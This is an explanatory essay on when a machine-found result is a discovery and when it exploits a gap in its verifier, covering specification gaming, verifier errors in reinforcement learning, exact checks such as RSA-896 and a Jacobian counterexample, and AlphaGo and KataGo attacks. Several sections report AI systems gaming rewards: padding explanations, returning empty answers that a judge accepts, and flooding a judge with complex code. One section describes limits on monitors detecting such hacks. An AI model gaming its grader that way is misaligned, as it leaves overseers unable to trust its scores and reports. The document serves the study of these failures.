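# When a surprising result found by a machine is a discovery: exact verifiers in games, programs and mathematics

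## Optimizers, verifiers and the difference between an exploit and a discovery

Many computer systems solve problems by search. One part, the optimizer, produces candidates, such as moves in a board game, short programs, sets of points or mathematical proofs. Another part, the verifier, accepts, rejects or scores them. The optimizer can be simulated evolution, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or a language model that writes code. It looks for high-scoring candidates, but its designers do not specify how to find them, so it often finds something they did not expect. The result may be a new piece of mathematics or may only exploit a gap in the scoring rules, and the score can be equally high in both cases.

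### The propose-and-check loop

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite computer programs in a loop. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system starts from a few simple programs. In each round, it picks some of the better-scoring programs and a language model alters them. An evaluator then runs and scores the new programs, and the best are used in the next round.

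*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) separates a fixed checker from an "evolvable block", typically a single function that proposes an object for the checker to examine. AlphaEvolve makes a small change to the function and keeps the change if the score goes up. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes the same process in terms of reinforcement learning, where the program is the state, an edit is an action and the score is the reward.

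Developers also train language models this way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Each round changes the model itself, whereas each round of AlphaEvolve changes a stock of programs. In either case, the optimizer doesn't need access to the verifier's code. Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that repeated reward feedback is enough.

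But the feedback has to vary between candidates. If nearly every candidate scores zero, the score doesn't distinguish a near miss from nonsense. In the combinatorics experiments, success on a problem named after the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota was so rare that the researchers added rewards for partial progress, such as producing more valid columns.

### A robot that flipped a block

Rewards for partial progress can also go wrong. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces a stack. So they added smaller rewards for earlier steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping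 it, compared with 1.00 for the stack. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, without checking the position of the fingers, because they reasoned that it could only be there if the arm was holding it.

In one version, the program measured from the wrong point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells the case and identifies the point as the bottom face of a red brick, which the arm was supposed to place on a blue one. Instead of picking the red brick up, the arm turned it over so that the bottom face pointed upward, and collected the reward.

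The intent is what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. In this case, they wanted a red block sitting on a blue one. The specification is the written condition that the verifier has to check, here that the red block's bottom face is high enough. The verifier is the code that reads the height from the simulator and assigns the reward. An exploit is an accepted candidate that fails the intent, like the flipped block. A discovery is an accepted candidate that meets the intent and that nobody knew before.

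A verifier is sound if it accepts only candidates that meet the specification, and exact if this holds without exception. A specification is adequate if no candidate can meet it while failing the intent. Whether the verifier or the specification failed in the robot's case depends on what one takes the specification to be. If it was "the bottom face is at least 3 cm up", the verifier was sound, since the flipped brick met that condition, but the specification was inadequate. Popov and colleagues, however, describe the condition as the brick being 3 cm above the table. On that reading the verifier was unsound, because it accepted a brick that still lay on the table.

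The arm behaves the same under both readings, but the repair is to the verifier's code if the verifier is unsound and to the condition it checks if the specification is inadequate. Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as an inadequate specification and write out a fuller condition: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue block. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these criteria. Popov and colleagues also found a way to use fewer conditions. They started training episodes at points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, so that some attempts began close to success. The reward for the finished stack was then enough by itself, and the arm learned the whole task within a million simulated steps.

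Searches for mathematical objects produce exploits too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists "meaningless progress" among the difficulties, in which some candidate programs return a value of an unexpected type and the evaluation function gives them a high score. Such a function is an unsound verifier because it gives wrong scores on inputs its writer never considered. In the work on ranking functions, AlphaEvolve's visual displays helped the researchers notice when a perfect score came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

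Since both terms refer to intent, the same behavior can be an exploit for one person and a success for another. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about their own field. A researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can reach a high score has no reason to object to a loophole and may even take it as a good sign, but someone who wants stacked blocks does have a reason to object. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised human experts, at the other. In their account, a solution's position depends on how correct the specification is, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two types apart.

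### Why checking can be easier than finding

A verifier has to run on every candidate, so the loop is practical only if each check takes little computing time. In AlphaEvolve, each evaluation has a fixed time budget, and the total computing time for evaluation grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. For some problems, checking takes almost no computing time compared with the search.

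Factoring is the standard example. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on numbers that are the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who could recover the primes from the product could read the messages, as Scientific American explained in its coverage of a factoring record. The company behind RSA published a series of such numbers as a public challenge, including RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits.

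On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle and that the record was the second in 16 days. On December 1, *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, still listed 896 bits as the largest size publicly factored and attributed the record to faster engineering, not a new mathematical method.

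The software runs the general number field sieve, the fastest published method for ordinary computers on numbers of this size. The sieve collects a huge number of arithmetical relations and combines them into two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. The difference between those two numbers often shares a factor with the target, and a short calculation extracts it. Collecting and combining the relations takes nearly all of the 30 GPU-years.

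Checking the outcome requires none of this. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the challenge number and its two 135-digit factors, and a reader can start the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391. Leaving aside powers of ten, the factors begin 6.366067 and 6.472182, which multiply to about 41.20234, and the challenge number begins 4120234. Long multiplication of the full factors takes 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit products, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a thousandth of a second.

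Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, without having to trust Weis, Claude, the software or the processors, or understand the sieve. The two factors are what mathematicians call a witness, an explicit object that settles a claim once someone has checked its properties. A verifier that checked only whether two whole numbers multiply to RSA-896 would accept the useless pair of 1 and RSA-896 itself, so it must also require both numbers to be greater than 1.

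A fast check does not make the search easy, either. Multiplying two wrong guesses shows that they are wrong but gives almost no hint of where the right ones are. This is an extreme form of the flat score in the Rota experiments. An optimizer that only proposed random 135-digit numbers would never finish. The sieve succeeds because it uses the structure of the problem.

Nobody has proved that finding must be harder than checking. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Eisele notes that the P versus NP question, which asks whether the two classes are the same, is still open. For factoring, the gap between finding and checking depends on the hardware. A large enough quantum computer could find the factors quickly with Shor's 1994 algorithm, although *Is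 RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored that way so far.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A correctly computed multiplication has no margin of error, but many verifiers can accept a wrong candidate or reject a right one. Ray defines a rate for each error. The false-positive rate, or false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of right candidates that it rejects.

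When a verifier wrongly rejects a good candidate, the loop loses that candidate, and perhaps a discovery, but the candidates it accepts are no worse. A bad candidate that is wrongly accepted does affect later results, because the next round builds on it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how, in language model training, average reward can rise while performance on the intended task declines, as the model produces wrongly accepted answers more often.

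Ray demonstrated this with deliberately faulty verifiers. One of them graded arithmetic answers by the first number in the response, so a response could mention the right number first, conclude with a different one and still get full marks. It accepted about 83 percent of the wrong answers that Ray had constructed to probe such weaknesses. A simple search over answer templates then reached an average reward of 0.967, while a stricter verifier judged only 0.154 of the answers correct. When the same search ran against the strict verifier, reward and correctness were both 0.762. In 94 of 100 trials, a search found an exploit within two queries. Ray chose both the bugs and the test answers, so the rates are a poor guide to verifiers in ordinary use, but the experiment shows that a search can find such a flaw from the reward alone.

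The strict verifier accepted no wrong answers in the experiment, but Ray cautions that this does not prove it would reject every possible wrong answer, so the result does not show that the verifier is exact. Ray also compared two existing open-source checkers on 60 wrong and 40 right answers. Both accepted all 40 right answers. The more lenient one also accepted 10 wrong answers. The stricter one accepted none, but it could parse only 76 percent of responses, compared with 90 percent for the lenient one. Ray warns that excessive strictness can lead to more wrong rejections when the range of valid formats is wider.

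Wrong rejections can harm learning more than wrong acceptances. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who found this when they added random errors of both kinds during training on school mathematics problems. Because those errors were random, the optimizer had no pattern to exploit, whereas a verifier that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer rewards the optimizer for producing more of it.

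Arunkumar and colleagues tested the effect of a patterned error in a verifier. They trained a small language model to explain an access-control program's decisions by naming the features of a request that led the program to allow or block it. Only 124,416 different situations are possible, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered in each. They then trained the model with a weaker verifier, which checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but ignored superfluous ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three determined the decision. Its score from the weak verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the researchers used the exact verifier as the reward instead, the true score rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The weak verifier also did clear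 damage in most repetitions with other models and software, though the amount varied a good deal.

A verifier's tendency to accept a certain kind of wrong answer does harm only if the optimizer can produce such answers, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies of verifier errors, points out. In reinforcement learning experiments reported in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that served as judge, until the researchers added a check on style. The answers that fool a judge can also be very simple. In one study in the synthesis, the judge answered only yes or no, and training on a set of mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs. Of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, 88 percent were empty.

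## The argument that exact checking turns exploits into results

A judge that accepts empty answers accepts something its designers did not want. If a verifier never did that, every accepted candidate would be what they wanted, however odd it looked. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The verifier accepts only candidates that meet the specification (soundness).
2. Every candidate that meets the specification also meets the intent (adequacy).
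3. Therefore every accepted candidate, however strange, meets the intent and is a real result.

To call the result a discovery takes a further premise, novelty: nobody knew it before.

The argument can also be written with sets. Let A be the set of candidates that the verifier accepts, S the set of those that meet the specification, and I the set of those that meet the intent. Soundness means that A lies inside S, and adequacy means that S lies inside I, so A lies inside I. An exploit would be a member of A outside I, so there are none. The discoveries are the members of A that nobody knew before.

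Good candidates may lie outside A because the verifier rejects them or the specification rules them out, but excluding them does not add exploits to A. If soundness or adequacy fails, A may contain exploits, though a particular accepted candidate can still be genuine. Researchers can therefore search with a rough verifier and check the results with an exact one.

### What exact checking settles

Krakovna and colleagues gave a short version of the argument in 2020, writing that an agent's creativity produces a desirable novel solution if the specification is right. Their "task specification" included the training environment as well as the reward, so they would count a bug in a simulator as a wrong specification. The numbered argument separates faults in the reward from faults in the environment.

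Exact checking partly removes the difficulty of telling desirable surprises from undesirable ones. The verifier gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a candidate meets the specification, and that answer is the same for everyone, however strange the candidate is. The verifier does not check whether the candidate meets the intent, so that question remains open.

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove a version of this limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They call an answer a "hack" if it passes the verifier but fails the intended task, and they compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. If the verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, the complete training record of prompts, answers, rewards and model parameters has the same probability distribution in both. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot determine whether there are any hacks.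 Even if the monitor is given the fact that hacks exist, it is not guaranteed to identify them.

The remedy for wrongly accepted answers is an audit, in which someone outside the loop checks whether particular accepted answers are correct. Someone outside the loop who knows the intent also has to compare the specification with it to establish whether the specification is adequate.

### Sound and unsound verifiers, adequate and inadequate specifications

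Soundness and adequacy can fail separately or together:

| | Adequate specification | Inadequate specification |
|---|---|---|
| Sound verifier | A polynomial map refutes the Jacobian conjecture, and anyone can check it by calculation. | A language model lists the labels of the examples when asked for the rule behind them. |
| Unsound verifier | A simulated hand hovers between the camera and an object, and a human evaluator takes this for a grasp. | A simulated robot that should learn to walk hooks its legs together and slides, thanks to a simulator bug. |

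A mechanical check doesn't help if it checks the wrong condition. In the labeling case, which *Checking the Checkers* includes in its synthesis, the checker was a deterministic logic program, but it tested only whether a response gave the right label for each example, so a plain list passed. From about step 250 of training, the true score stalled while the reward kept rising, and by step 500 the two were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale.

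The hovering hand and the sliding robot both come from Krakovna and colleagues. The designers wanted the hand to grasp, but the evaluator saw only the camera's view. If the specification was only to cover ground, the robot's case involves two faults, because the specification allowed sliding when walking was wanted, and the simulator's physics was also wrong. As with the Lego arm, a different reading of the specification would move the case to another cell.

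One set of AlphaEvolve experiments needed both kinds of repair. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Gergely Bérczi used the system to evolve programs that reconstruct a graph, a set of points joined by lines, from copies that each lack one point. Early verifiers compared graphs by a hash, a short fingerprint that two different graphs can share, so a program could pass with the wrong graph. Bérczi switched to exact comparison, which made the verifier sound. He also shuffled the order of the points in every copy, because a program could otherwise have used a consistent order to return the right graph without solving the intended problem.

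### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises by the definition of an exploit. The argument is still informative, because its premises are claims about a particular verifier and a particular specification, and those claims can be false.

Erdős Problem 728, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how much adequacy can require. It asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a, b and n are whole numbers and a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) notes that the question as written has easy answers. If b equals n, for instance, the two products are identical and a can be as large as one likes. An exact verifier would rightly accept that answer. To exclude such cases, Sothanaphan requires a and b to be smaller than n by at least a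 fixed proportion.

The argument is useful because it lets a researcher examine the verifier and the specification once instead of judging every strange candidate separately. The conclusion then covers all later candidates, including ones nobody anticipated.

The objection succeeds if people adjust the intent afterward to fit whatever the verifier accepted, because the specification is then guaranteed to be adequate. One safeguard is to fix the specification before the result is found. Porto (2026) reports in *Beyond Correctness* that the formal checks of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture used a statement of the conjecture registered in advance.

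### Why the source of a checked result does not matter

An exact check makes the source of a result irrelevant to whether we should believe it. The objection that results from untrustworthy sources deserve less belief therefore applies only before the check. Caution is reasonable at that stage because language models make mistakes, and training against a weak verifier can make their wrong answers more convincing.

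Keller formulated the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the whole map can also be reversed. A map that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place would refute it.

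In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced such a map for lists of three numbers, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The announcement was a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Terence Tao describes the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

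A reader can check part of this by hand. The map's third coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. The first point gives 0, the second gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the third gives −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The other two coordinates also agree at all three points, and the determinant is −2 everywhere. Porto notes that a computer can do the whole calculation in seconds. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map independently with Isabelle, a program for verifying formal proofs.

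*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes asking Claude, a day or two after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. Its denial is no evidence against the calculation, which would be just as valid if a random number generator had produced the map.

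Computer scientists build software on the same principle. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return evidence with every answer. Suppose a program has to decide whether the points of a graph can be colored red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no. A certifying program also supplies a coloring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. An odd loop rules out a coloring because colors have to alternate along it, which would make its starting point both red and green.

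As with the factors of RSA-896, users don't have to trust or understand the program that produced the evidence. They don't even need to know that every graph without a coloring contains an odd loop. But McConnell and colleagues insist that users must be able to see why the evidence proves the answer, in addition to having a simple checker.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if an expert can be convinced by its steps alone, without relying on how anyone produced them. Easwaran contrasts such proofs with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number is prime by applying a quick calculation to randomly chosen smaller numbers. If the number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will show that it isn't, and if it is prime, none will. A number that is not prime passes ten random trials with a probability of at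 most one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Ten trials that a candidate passes are evidence that it is prime only if the numbers used in them were chosen at random. A list of ten such trials wouldn't convince a distrustful reader, because a dishonest source could have picked numbers for which the candidate passes. But a single trial that the candidate fails proves that it is not prime, no matter who chose the number.

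The definition of soundness in the theory of interactive proofs allows for dishonest sources. In lecture slides from MIT, soundness means that no "lying prover" can get the verifier to accept a false claim with a probability above a fixed limit. For an exact verifier, that limit is zero. If the limit is higher, the source's reliability matters, because some accepted claims may be false.

The source of a result also matters to people who cannot run the check. Easwaran points out that even mathematicians rely on testimony for results outside their specialty. With a transferable proof, they could instead check any step themselves, given enough time and training.

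### Why a failed search proves nothing

An exact verifier gives a guarantee only about the candidates it accepts. If a search ends without an accepted candidate, there may be nothing to find, or the optimizer may have searched in the wrong places. Mathematicians went 87 years without finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, although one existed. According to Tao's post, the two-dimensional case was still open in July 2026, and the lack of a known counterexample does not prove that case either.

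A failed search can be evidence that no solution exists if its chance of missing one is known. Easwaran describes a method that uses DNA to look for a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A chemist encodes the points and links as DNA strands, mixes many copies and filters out everything except complete routes. Any strand that remains encodes a route, which others can check without trusting the chemistry. If no strand remains, there is probably no route, and the chemist can make the chance of error as small as desired by using more copies. Nobody can calculate the chance that a language model has missed a solution after trying several thousand programs. Proving that no solution exists requires a search that covers every possibility or a separate piece of evidence, such as the odd loop.

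### True, new, useful and understood

"Real result" can mean true, new, useful or understood, and it is easy to establish one of these and then claim another. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) calls this "claim drift". According to Li, a program test or proof checker supports the claim that a candidate satisfies the stated constraints, but does not by itself support a broad empirical claim or an explanation.

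An exact check shows that a result is true only for what the specification covers. In Bérczi's experiments, an evolved program correctly reconstructed all 1,420 graphs of one type in its test set. That result covers only those graphs, and Bérczi conjectured that the method works for typical graphs of this type.

A proof checker does not examine what other people have written, so it cannot establish that a result is new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized them for mechanical checking. The proof of one of these problems, number 397, was correct, but the result was not a discovery. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that the problem turned out to have been set in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

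Such cases are common. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 30, 2026. It found 57 results with little human involvement for which no comparable earlier work had been identified, and 24 for which people identified such work only afterward. In a project on Banach spaces, a topic in analysis, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) lists 126 full solutions, 140 questions that the literature had already answered, and 116 whose answers followed from published results.

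One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* therefore treats its own claims of novelty as provisional until researchers who know the area have examined the literature more thoroughly. Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by AI without human help. A participant in the online discussion searched the literature, and Sothanaphan's account describes closely related earlier results but no earlier solution.

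Porto built a program to automate such searches, using two indexes of 9.2 million and 8.07 million mathematical statements. In tests on papers that their authors had withdrawn as duplicates, the earlier results they duplicated were often missing from the indexes because they predated online preprints. Checking only a library of formal proofs would be worse, because it would miss published results that nobody has formalized and count trivial statements as new if nobody had added them.

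A true and new result can still be useless. The factors of RSA-896, for instance, don't decrypt anyone's messages, because the number was only a challenge. Factoring it is useful only for what it shows about the security of other keys.

A correct result also does not have to be understood. Easwaran notes that mathematicians publish proofs that explain very little if they are the first proofs of interesting results. For the Jacobian map, Tao points out that all the non-constant coefficients of the determinant, of which there can be up to 1,329, have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree as the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation for much of this apparent coincidence. Tao verifies one remaining step by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

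## Surprise, and what was checked in AlphaGo's move 37

Anyone can check the Jacobian map without deciding whether it is surprising. The best-known surprising result by a machine is move 37, which AlphaGo played in a game of Go. It is easy to measure how surprising the move was, but nobody can check exactly whether it was right.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, each trying to control more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone that Lee had just played. Players call this a shoulder hit and usually make it closer to the edge. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that commentators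 at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017).

### Surprise depends on the predictor

The surprise of an event depends on the probability a person or model assigned to it beforehand. If that probability is p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

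After the match, Google estimated from its data that a human would play move 37 with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That is 13.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than for thirteen heads in a row. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger open-source program, reports that a recent version's network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent, or 2 bits. Treating all 325 empty points as equally likely gives 8.3 bits, so the move was more surprising to someone who knew how humans play than to someone guessing blindly.

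The figures of 13.3 and 2 bits are compatible because they come from different predictors of the same move. Google's estimate is about human players, while KataGo's network predicts which move KataGo's own search will prefer. Human expectations have changed too. In comments that Google DeepMind (2017) published a year after the match, the professional Zhou Ruiyang said AlphaGo had made players feel that no move was impossible anymore.

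Surprise also doesn't show that a move is good, because strong players avoid terrible moves as well as unfamiliar ones. Judging move 37 requires knowing how AlphaGo arrived at it and what anyone checked afterward.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. Its policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move. The researchers trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human player's move correctly 57 percent of the time. They then had a copy of it play against earlier versions of itself, rewarding it only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Finally, they used games that this improved copy played against itself to train a value network,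 which predicts the winner from a given position.

To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates many continuations of the game. For each move, it stores the average value Q of the continuations it has tried, the number of visits N and the probability P from the policy network trained on human games. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest Q + u, where the bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N). The bonus steers early simulations toward moves that humans would play, but it shrinks as visits add up, so Q then matters more. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a quick game from there to the end. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

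Move 37 had a probability of 1 in 10,000, so its starting bonus would have been 2,500 times smaller than that of a move at 25 percent. Bailey infers that its value must have been very high to make up for this. That value probably came from the value network, since the quick games also imitate human play. An interview published by the University of Toronto similarly describes a search that starts from human-like preferences but can override them if it finds moves with better outcomes. Bailey adds that move 37 was not inevitable, because self-play involves random choices and another training run might never have explored moves of this kind.

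### What the result of a game establishes

Go has no hidden information and no element of chance, so every position has a definite outcome if both sides play perfectly. A move is a mistake if it makes that outcome worse for the player. But calculating the outcome from the start of the game would mean searching about 250¹⁵⁰ sequences of moves, a number with 360 digits. Silver and colleagues therefore used the value network's estimate instead.

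Under the rules of Go, only the winner can be checked exactly. All five games of the match against Lee ended in resignation, so nobody had to count the points. A resignation settles the winner, but it doesn't prove that the winner would have won with perfect play from both sides. AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 20 percent. In game two Lee resigned, with AlphaGo, playing Black, a few points ahead according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016).

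AlphaGo made 106 moves in that game, and the win alone doesn't show which of them helped and which were mistakes that Lee failed to punish. Silver and colleagues had the same problem when they trained the value network on complete games, in which every position shares one result. The network memorized the games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They solved the problem by taking one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

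An exact solver can check a single move near the end of a game. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna (2024) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles with perfect solutions from such a solver. Move 37 came far too early for an exact check, when most of the board was still empty, so later assessments of it rely on stronger programs, which also estimate. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a computer analysis of the game, KataGo would have played the same move after first exchanging one other pair of moves. KataGo's main developer considers move 37 good but not a turning point. Modern programs' evaluations of the game hardly change over that move and the next few. Lee's reply was sound, and both players had alternatives that were roughly as good.

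Hassabis still called the move "decisive" in 2026, on the grounds that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page calls it "pivotal". But a stone can turn out to be useful even if another move would have given the same chance of winning. The engine analysis is better evidence of whether the move was decisive than the result of one game, because it compares the move with its alternatives.

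Krakovna and colleagues placed move 37 at the desirable end of their spectrum of unexpected solutions. The exact check supports this placement for the game as a whole, because AlphaGo won, as its designers intended, but only estimates support it for the move by itself.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Two games later, Lee played a move that was equally surprising by Google's measure, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo held a strong position in game four when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones in the center on move 78. Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, records that commentators found move 78 brilliant and AlphaGo's reply a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

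Analysts later found an answer to the wedge. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion, the amateur player Solomon argued that a reply one point away from AlphaGo's would have been stronger. luigi (2018), in *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, attributes the same view to the professional Kim Myungwan. The answer was hard to find, and luigi understood that Leela Zero, another strong program, had missed it too. By 2020, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* reported that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead after the wedge, move 78.

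AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was slow to reflect the mistake. It was 70 percent just after Lee's move and collapsed only around move 87. *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016), another forum thread, summarizes a talk by Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team. Huang said that the right answer may have been too deep for the search to find, or that the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. He also said that the latest version answered the move correctly.

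Moves 37 and 78 were equally surprising, and the player who made each one won that game. Stronger programs still rate move 37 as good, but move 78 probably fails against the best reply. Whether move 78 was good depends on how "good" is specified. If a good move must hold up against perfect play, it probably was not. But Lee was behind and had to beat AlphaGo, and Solomon thought move 78 was his best available move for doing so.

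### A win under a literal scoring rule

Lee had found a weakness in AlphaGo during play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversaries, to find weaknesses in KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the adversary's own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position, and used it in its search to predict KataGo's replies.

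The first adversary secured one corner of the board and left some of its stones inside the area that KataGo had surrounded. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo was using the Tromp–Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go that treats every stone still on the board as alive and counts an empty area for a player only if it touches no stones of the other color. The adversary therefore scored its corner, while its stray stones kept KataGo from scoring the area around them. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search.

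Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. Tromp–Taylor scoring leaves out this agreement so that a program can count the score exactly. It gives the same winner as human scoring only if both sides capture dead stones before they pass.

The adversary won under the rules that KataGo's developers had trained it to use, and the scoring program made no error. KataGo also failed at its own task, because it could have prevented the loss by playing on. But anyone who wanted a program that outplays KataGo at Go as people play it would call the result an exploit. The verifier was sound, but the specification was inadequate for that purpose. Wang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so the result was what they wanted. They then forbade KataGo to pass while further play could still change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000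 games against the new version.

### Captures that KataGo did not foresee

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version, and the second adversary found a strategy that works under any scoring rule. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. More search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

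The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, so a win over KataGo is an exact fact but not an adequate measure of playing strength. Wang and colleagues used the adversary's weakness to distinguish an attack from ordinary improvement. They would have hesitated to call its wins an attack if it had simply been a stronger player.

The final score was exact in all these games, and the error was in KataGo's evaluation. For most of a typical lost game, its value network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99 percent, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. KataGo had learned from the exact results of games against itself, but each result applied only to the game that produced it, and the network's evaluations weren't accurate in these new positions. Other learned evaluators can fail in the same way. The exact score also helped the attack, because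 it reliably showed the adversary which strategies worked.

People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

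### Why retraining did not remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against a defended network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense, after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and two others. None of the three withstood new adversaries. An adversary that aimed for a larger, oblong ring won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

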